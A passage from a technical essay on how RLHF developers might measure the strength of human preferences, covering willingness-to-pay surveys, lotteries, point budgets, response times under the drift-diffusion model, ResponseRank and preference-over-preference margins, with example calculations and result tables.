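With $100, the annotator would pay $9.52 for an improvement worth 0.1 units of utility, $63 for one worth 1 and just under $100 for one worth 10. Willingness to pay therefore levels off, much like a clipped reward, and compresses the strongest preferences most. A richer annotator would also pay more for the same improvement. Dividing each annotator's payments by their standard deviation reduces that difference but can't undo the compression.

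### Prices or attitudes?

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) raise the more basic objection that dollar answers to hypothetical questions about public issues mostly express how strongly people feel, and so may not be prices at all. Visitors to a San Francisco museum evaluated 37 public issues, such as a threat to the peregrine falcon. Some said what they would pay for a remedy, and others rated the issue's importance, their support for action or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The average dollar amounts ranked the issues much as the ratings did, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.84. Kahneman and colleagues add that dollar answers are less precise than ratings and easier to bias.

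CardinalPrefs fits this description better than a study of ordinary shopping would. The annotators had not written the prompts and had no use for most of the answers, so a dollar amount for better medical advice is probably closer to an opinion about its importance than to a purchase. That could still be useful, because importance is roughly what the developer wants to know. But the museum correlations concern the order of issues and don't show whether ratings or dollars give the right distances between them, which reward training needs.

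Feelings also respond weakly to quantity. In one experiment, separate groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Kahneman and colleagues attribute such answers to people picturing a typical case and valuing that. In RLHF, annotators don't need to consider how many users will ask a question, because the mix of training prompts accounts for it, but they do need to consider quantity within a response. If an answer with five dangerous errors looks about as bad to them as an answer with one, the reward model will learn to penalize the other four very little.

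Economists dispute how general this insensitivity is. Critics of such surveys had claimed that there were few tests with independent samples besides their own, but *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts more than 30. For training, though, an improvement five times as valuable must get an amount five times as large, not just a larger amount.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues raise the same doubt about all human labels, arguing that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or construct one on the spot from the context, especially on questions of values. Asking for a number doesn't solve this, and it may make an improvised answer look more precise than it is. The developer could at least measure the problem by asking the same annotator the same question a week later.

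### Random prices, gambles and budgets

Economists have ways to give people a financial reason to answer truthfully. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, a person states an amount, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person must buy at that price. If an improvement is worth $5 to someone, saying $8 risks having to buy at $7, and saying $3 risks missing a price of $4, so the best answer is $5. Whitfill and Slocum consider real payments too difficult to use with language models. A developer could try them with users who ask their own questions, by showing the worse answer and selling the better one, though it would be indefensible to charge someone to see the correct drug dose.

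Whitfill and Slocum suggest two other methods for future work, inferring values from choices between lotteries and giving annotators a fixed budget. Lotteries need no money. A developer could ask an annotator to choose between fixing a spelling mistake for certain and correcting a medical answer with probability p. If the annotator is indifferent, then

p·(value of the medical correction) = value of the spelling fix.

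In the earlier three-prompt example, where the medical correction is worth 100 and a style improvement 0.2, the annotator should be indifferent between a certain style improvement and a probability p = 0.002 of getting the medical correction. This answer already gives a utility for gambles, which the average reward in RLHF requires, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about the value of a dollar.

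Few people can tell whether they are indifferent at 0.002 or at 0.02, and the difference changes the value of the medical correction tenfold. An intermediate improvement would help. The annotator might be indifferent between a 5% chance of the medical correction and repairing a factual slip for certain, and between a 4% chance of that repair and the spelling fix. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.002, but also compounds any errors in them.

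With a fixed budget, an annotator might divide 100 points among ten improvements. This makes the tradeoffs explicit because points given to one improvement can't be given to another, whereas one survey answer doesn't limit the next. Every annotator has the same total, so the method builds in an exchange rate between people. A worse problem is that the value of a point depends on what else is in the batch. If a batch has one medical correction worth 100 units and nine style improvements worth 0.2 units each, a style improvement gets about 0.2 points. In a batch of ten such style improvements, each gets 10 points, about 50 times as many for the same change. GRPO causes the same distortion when it gives every prompt an equal spread of rewards. The developer could convert all the points to a common unit by including the same reference improvement in every batch, as long as it is large enough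 to receive a measurable share of the points.

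## Inferring strength from response times, agreement and comparisons of pairs

Amounts of money, budgets and lotteries require annotators to put a number on an improvement, which few people do reliably. Developers can instead infer strength from how quickly annotators choose or how often they agree, or ask them which of two preferences is stronger.

### Why strong preferences tend to be fast

Psychologists explain the speed of choices with the drift-diffusion model. An annotator starts with no evidence either way and accumulates it until the total reaches a threshold, a for the first response or −a for the second. After time τ, the total is

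E(τ) = Δ·τ + B(τ),

where Δ is the reward difference and B is random noise. As Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) explain in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, the annotator then chooses the first response with probability σ(2aΔ), which is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units. The average decision time is a·tanh(aΔ)/Δ, or a² when Δ is zero. The table shows both for a = 1.

| Reward difference Δ | Share choosing the better response | Average decision time |
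|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 99.99999% | 0.125 |

Doubling Δ from 4 to 8 barely changes the choices but halves the decision time. Response times could therefore provide information on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, which is where the Bradley-Terry model has the least.

If a choice of the first response counts as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(aΔ), and dividing it by the average time gives Δ/a. If the noise were s times as large, the average choice would be tanh(aΔ/s²) and the average time (a/Δ)·tanh(aΔ/s²), but their ratio would still be Δ/a. Choices alone can't separate value from noise in this way. The ratio does depend on the threshold a, which represents caution. If annotators set a threshold twice as high for medical answers as for limericks, a medical improvement of the same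 value will look half as strong.

Most datasets have one choice and one time per pair, so a developer can't compute these averages directly. Sawarni and colleagues train the reward model to minimize

(Y − r₀·(T − t) − r·t)²,

where Y is the choice, T the observed time, r the reward difference being learned, r₀ a rough first estimate of it, and t an estimate of the average time for such a pair. When r and r₀ are equal, t cancels and leaves Y − r·T, which averages zero at the true reward difference if a = 1. Small errors in t therefore do little harm. For linear reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary training grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially.

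Their method also had lower error in experiments, including one on pairs of generated images. But they simulated every choice and response time with the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments show only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

### What times identify when choices do not

Economists have asked what can be inferred from response times without such a specific model. In *Time Will Tell* (2021; working paper 2018), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer start from the fact that an analyst can infer nothing about average utility from choice frequencies without assuming something about the noise. In their example, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20, and her attitude to risk varies between occasions. She takes the certain unit 60% of the time, but the lottery has the higher average utility because her preference for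 it is much stronger on some of the occasions when she chooses it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that people choose faster when the difference in utility they feel at that moment is larger. They prove that option x has at least as high an average utility as option y if, for every time limit t, people choose x before t at least as often as they choose y before t. To see why, let V be the momentary advantage of x over y. Choosing x before t means that V is above some level c, and choosing y before t means that V is below −c. The average of V is

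∫₀^∞ [P(V > c) − P(V < −c)] dc,

so if the bracket is never negative, neither is the average. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster a stronger preference makes people choose.

The argument also works if V varies between people rather than between occasions. In the earlier example of pooled comparisons, 51 people preferred response A by 1 unit and 49 preferred B by 100. The 49 would choose first, so B would lead 49 to 0 before A won 51 to 49. The condition then holds for neither response. The response times give the analyst reason not to trust the majority, but they don't establish that B is better on average.

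Learning more from response times requires stronger assumptions about how preference strength affects speed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) assumes that each annotator follows a drift-diffusion model with their own reward differences, and estimates the average of those differences across annotators. Averaging puts different people's preferences on a common scale. If annotators differ in how much evidence they need before choosing, but the method treats these thresholds as equal, cautious annotators count for less. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses the drift-diffusion model, to adapt a reward model to new people from a few examples, and shows that choices alone are not always enough for this.

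If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose x has an average advantage of v > 0 over y and people choose x with probability p. By symmetry, the momentary advantage exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, which is 1 − p of the time. The fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of x therefore come from advantages above 2v, and the response time at that percentile corresponds to an advantage of 2v. A shorter time there means a larger v, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare pairs at this percentile instead of at the mean or median. It is the 25th percentile if 80% choose x and the 67th if 60% do.

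Using response times to compare preference strength between two pairs requires many timed choices for each pair, and the relationship between strength and speed must be the same for both. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) extends the approach to questions such as how happiness rises with income, and also relies on a link between strength and speed. For language models, that link is the weakest part of the approach, because people need time to read before they can choose.

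### ResponseRank: using only the order

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes that faster choices indicate stronger preferences only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. It ranks the choices in each group by speed and trains the reward model to give faster ones larger reward differences. Developers can also rank by other signals, such as agreement among annotators.

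The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Let Δ₁, …, Δₙ be the reward differences between the chosen and rejected responses, ordered from the fastest comparison to the slowest. The model gives this order the probability

P = Π_j exp(Δ_j)/(exp(Δ_j) + … + exp(Δₙ) + 1).

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero, which is always ranked last. This ranking pushes every Δ above zero, so the reward model also learns which response won. With a single real comparison, the formula reduces to σ(Δ), the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

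Suppose a group has three comparisons. If the reward model gives them differences of 2, 1 and 0.5 in the correct order, P is 18%. If it gives them the same differences in reverse order, P is 3%, and if it gives all three a difference of 1, P is 9%. Training therefore spreads the differences out in the order of the response times.

Only the order of the response times matters, so a choice that took 1.2 seconds ranks above one that took 1.3 seconds just as it ranks above one that took a minute. This protects training from outliers, but the sizes of the reward differences then come from the Plackett-Luce curve and from how the network generalizes. Once a ranking is correct, multiplying all its differences by a number above 1 raises P further, so the unit of reward can grow without limit, as it did with learned thresholds.

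Grouping also removes some comparisons of strength. If a developer groups prompts by subject, the rankings can't directly show that medical corrections matter more than better rhymes.

### A measure of learned strength

Kaufmann and colleagues judge their models by the correlation they also used to test ordinary Bradley-Terry training. For pairs of items X and X′ drawn at random, it is

Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)|),

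where u is the true utility and û the model's estimate. Multiplying either by a constant has no effect, which avoids the problem of units that made Whitfill and Slocum's squared errors hard to interpret. Taking absolute values separates strength from order so completely that a model with every preference reversed would score a perfect 1, so the measure needs to accompany accuracy.

It also requires the true utilities, which nobody has for real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest substituting a Bradley-Terry model trained on a much larger dataset. This would help test how efficiently a method learns, but it would penalize a method for correctly distinguishing the drug dose from the spelling mistake whenever the substitute did not.

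### Simulated annotators and real ones

In the simulations, each model trained on 50 comparisons from five groups of annotators who worked at different speeds. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Simulated choices and times | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
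| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the data. The saving was smallest for the drift-diffusion annotators, whom psychologists would probably consider the most realistic. ResponseRank did worse than Bradley-Terry when the response times were shuffled, and also when all the comparisons were ranked together without grouping them. (The paper's text says the ungrouped version stayed slightly above Bradley-Terry, but its tables show the opposite.) The method therefore depends on grouping, and in the simulations the groups matched the differences in speed exactly.

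The language-model experiments used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 human annotators, with four annotations per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen annotation per comparison and tested them on RewardBench 2, which is harder than the original RewardBench. Each score is an average over 30 runs.

| Signal used to rank the comparisons | RewardBench 2 |
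|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

This was the only experiment with real human response times, and they did no better than a random order. MultiPref's times include the minutes annotators spent rating strength and justifying their answers, so they are a poor measure of how long people took to decide. Response times from a simpler task might still help, but nobody has yet shown that they do when training a language model's reward.

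Using annotator agreement to infer preference strength, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. But each agreement score needs four annotations, so a developer would need 2.8 times as many annotations as when collecting one per pair. The ranking does seem to use those annotations well, because adding the same agreement scores to the Bradley-Terry loss as soft labels raised the Bradley-Terry model's score by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

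The agreement score also mixes agreement with strength of preference. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other response and divides by four. Four people who slightly prefer the same response produce a score of 0.5, and so do three who clearly prefer one response and one who clearly prefers the other. Changing the weight of a slight preference to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference.

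For the control experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues used three simulated robots and a driving task. They ranked comparisons by the exact difference in reward between two stretches of behavior rather than by human judgments. Without added noise, policies trained with ResponseRank ended with higher rewards in three of the four tasks, but the results were averages of only five runs and most of the gaps were within the uncertainty. These results suggest that accurate information about preference strength may improve a policy, but getting that information from people remains a problem.

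### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking for the order directly. An annotator sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. If it is the first, the rewards should satisfy

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

The question of which of two preferences is stronger also appears in difference measurement, and Chittepu and colleagues trace it to MACBETH, a method from decision analysis that builds a value scale from judgments about differences. The two preferences can concern different prompts, so the answers can show that improving a medical answer matters more than improving a limerick, which ordinary comparisons of responses to one prompt never show.

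In their version of DPO, the weaker preference supplies the margin for the stronger one. The loss is

−log σ(Δ_strong − m),

where m is the current reward difference of the weaker preference. Training treats m as fixed, since otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Margins grew out of control in early versions, so Chittepu and colleagues also clip m between zero and a maximum and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the policy. Meta had to choose Llama 2's margins by hand, while here only the maximum is a free choice, though clipping again stops the method from distinguishing among the strongest preferences.

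Ranking improvements by strength may not show whether the strongest improvement outweighs several weaker ones combined. In the earlier three-prompt example, the medical correction was worth 100 and the two style improvements 0.2 each. An annotator would rank the medical correction first, but she would also do so if it were worth only 0.3, which is less than the two style improvements combined. To rule out that possibility, the developer would need responses of intermediate quality, so that the comparisons cover smaller steps.

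Chittepu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate each response. They used the gap between two responses' ratings to decide which preferences were stronger, but did not give their method the ratings themselves. The table compares two versions of the method, which pair the preferences differently, against versions of DPO that were given the gaps. Win rates were determined using UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

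| Training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation with rating gaps | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | |
| Margin equal to the rating gap | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by the rating gap | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Comparisons of preferences, each one equally often the stronger | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Comparisons of preferences, paired at random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

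The version with the highest accuracy did not produce the best policy. It got more of the weak preferences right and more of the strong ones wrong, which raises accuracy because every pair counts equally. Random pairing gives strong preferences more weight, because only the stronger preference in each pair trains the policy. A preference stronger than 90% of the others is used nine times as often as one stronger than only 10%. Some of the gain may come from this extra weight instead of the margin. But multiplying the loss by the rating gap also gives strong preferences more weight, and the resulting policy won far less often.

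In a second test, which started from 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged which ones were stronger. The method won 62.2% of its comparisons with plain DPO, while DPO with margins equal to the rating gaps won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the method's lead was within the margin of uncertainty, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was almost the same as plain DPO's.

No humans judged strength in either test. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that people are more consistent when they compare items than when they rate them, which makes the proposal plausible. But each question involves up to two prompts and four responses, and people may find it hard to compare a small improvement in a proof's clarity with a small improvement in a condolence letter's kindness. A small human study could measure how often annotators agree on such questions and whether their answers are transitive.

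### Strength estimated by other models

Some developers had already estimated preference strength with models instead of asking people. According to Chittepu and colleagues, the second part of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (2024) trained an ensemble of reward models and set each pair's margin to the ensemble's average difference in reward between the two responses. Margin Matching, another 2024 method, turned estimated gaps in quality into soft labels, so that a gap of m became a target probability of σ(m).

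Averaging several reward models reduces the differences between training runs, which can be large when people are nearly unanimous, as in Xu and Kankanhalli's example. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. If they all learned from plain choices, they will all tend to rate the spelling fix as highly as the corrected drug dose. Soft labels have the same limitation if they are based on gaps from a model trained on plain choices. The developer gets a more stable estimate of how often people would agree, but is still assuming that agreement measures strength.

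### Reading time, obviousness and importance

In MultiPref, response time correlates much more strongly with the length of the text than with agreement. For the typical annotator, Kaufmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between time and length, but only −0.08 between time and agreement. When they compared only texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. These figures show that response time mostly reflects something other than what people value, but it may still contain some information about that, because agreement is itself an imperfect proxy for strength.

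Suppose an annotator spends 150 seconds reading two medical answers and 2 seconds deciding, then 15 seconds reading two limericks and 8 seconds deciding. Her faster decision on the medical answers suggests a stronger preference, but her total times, 152 and 23 seconds, suggest the reverse. Putting long and short texts in separate groups removes this error, but the developer can then no longer compare the strength of her medical and limerick preferences. A developer could instead record when annotators finish reading, perhaps by showing the choice buttons only after they say they are ready, though many people will have started to decide by then.

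Even a perfect record of decision time would partly measure how easy a choice is. An annotator may notice a spelling mistake at once but need a minute to work out that a drug dose is dangerous. Careful people raise their decision threshold when a mistake would matter, so they respond more slowly and their preference looks weaker. Someone who clicks at random to finish early appears to have a strong preference in every comparison.

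Inferring strength from annotator agreement avoids the problems with response times, but it still makes obvious preferences look stronger, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger could separate obviousness from importance, if the instructions ask which improvement matters more and the annotators can recognize the danger.

A developer can test any of these signals on pairs where nearly everyone agrees which response is better but the stakes differ. Medical experts could rank the pairs by how important the improvement is, and the developer could check whether annotators' response times, their agreement or ordinary annotators' answers reproduce that ranking.
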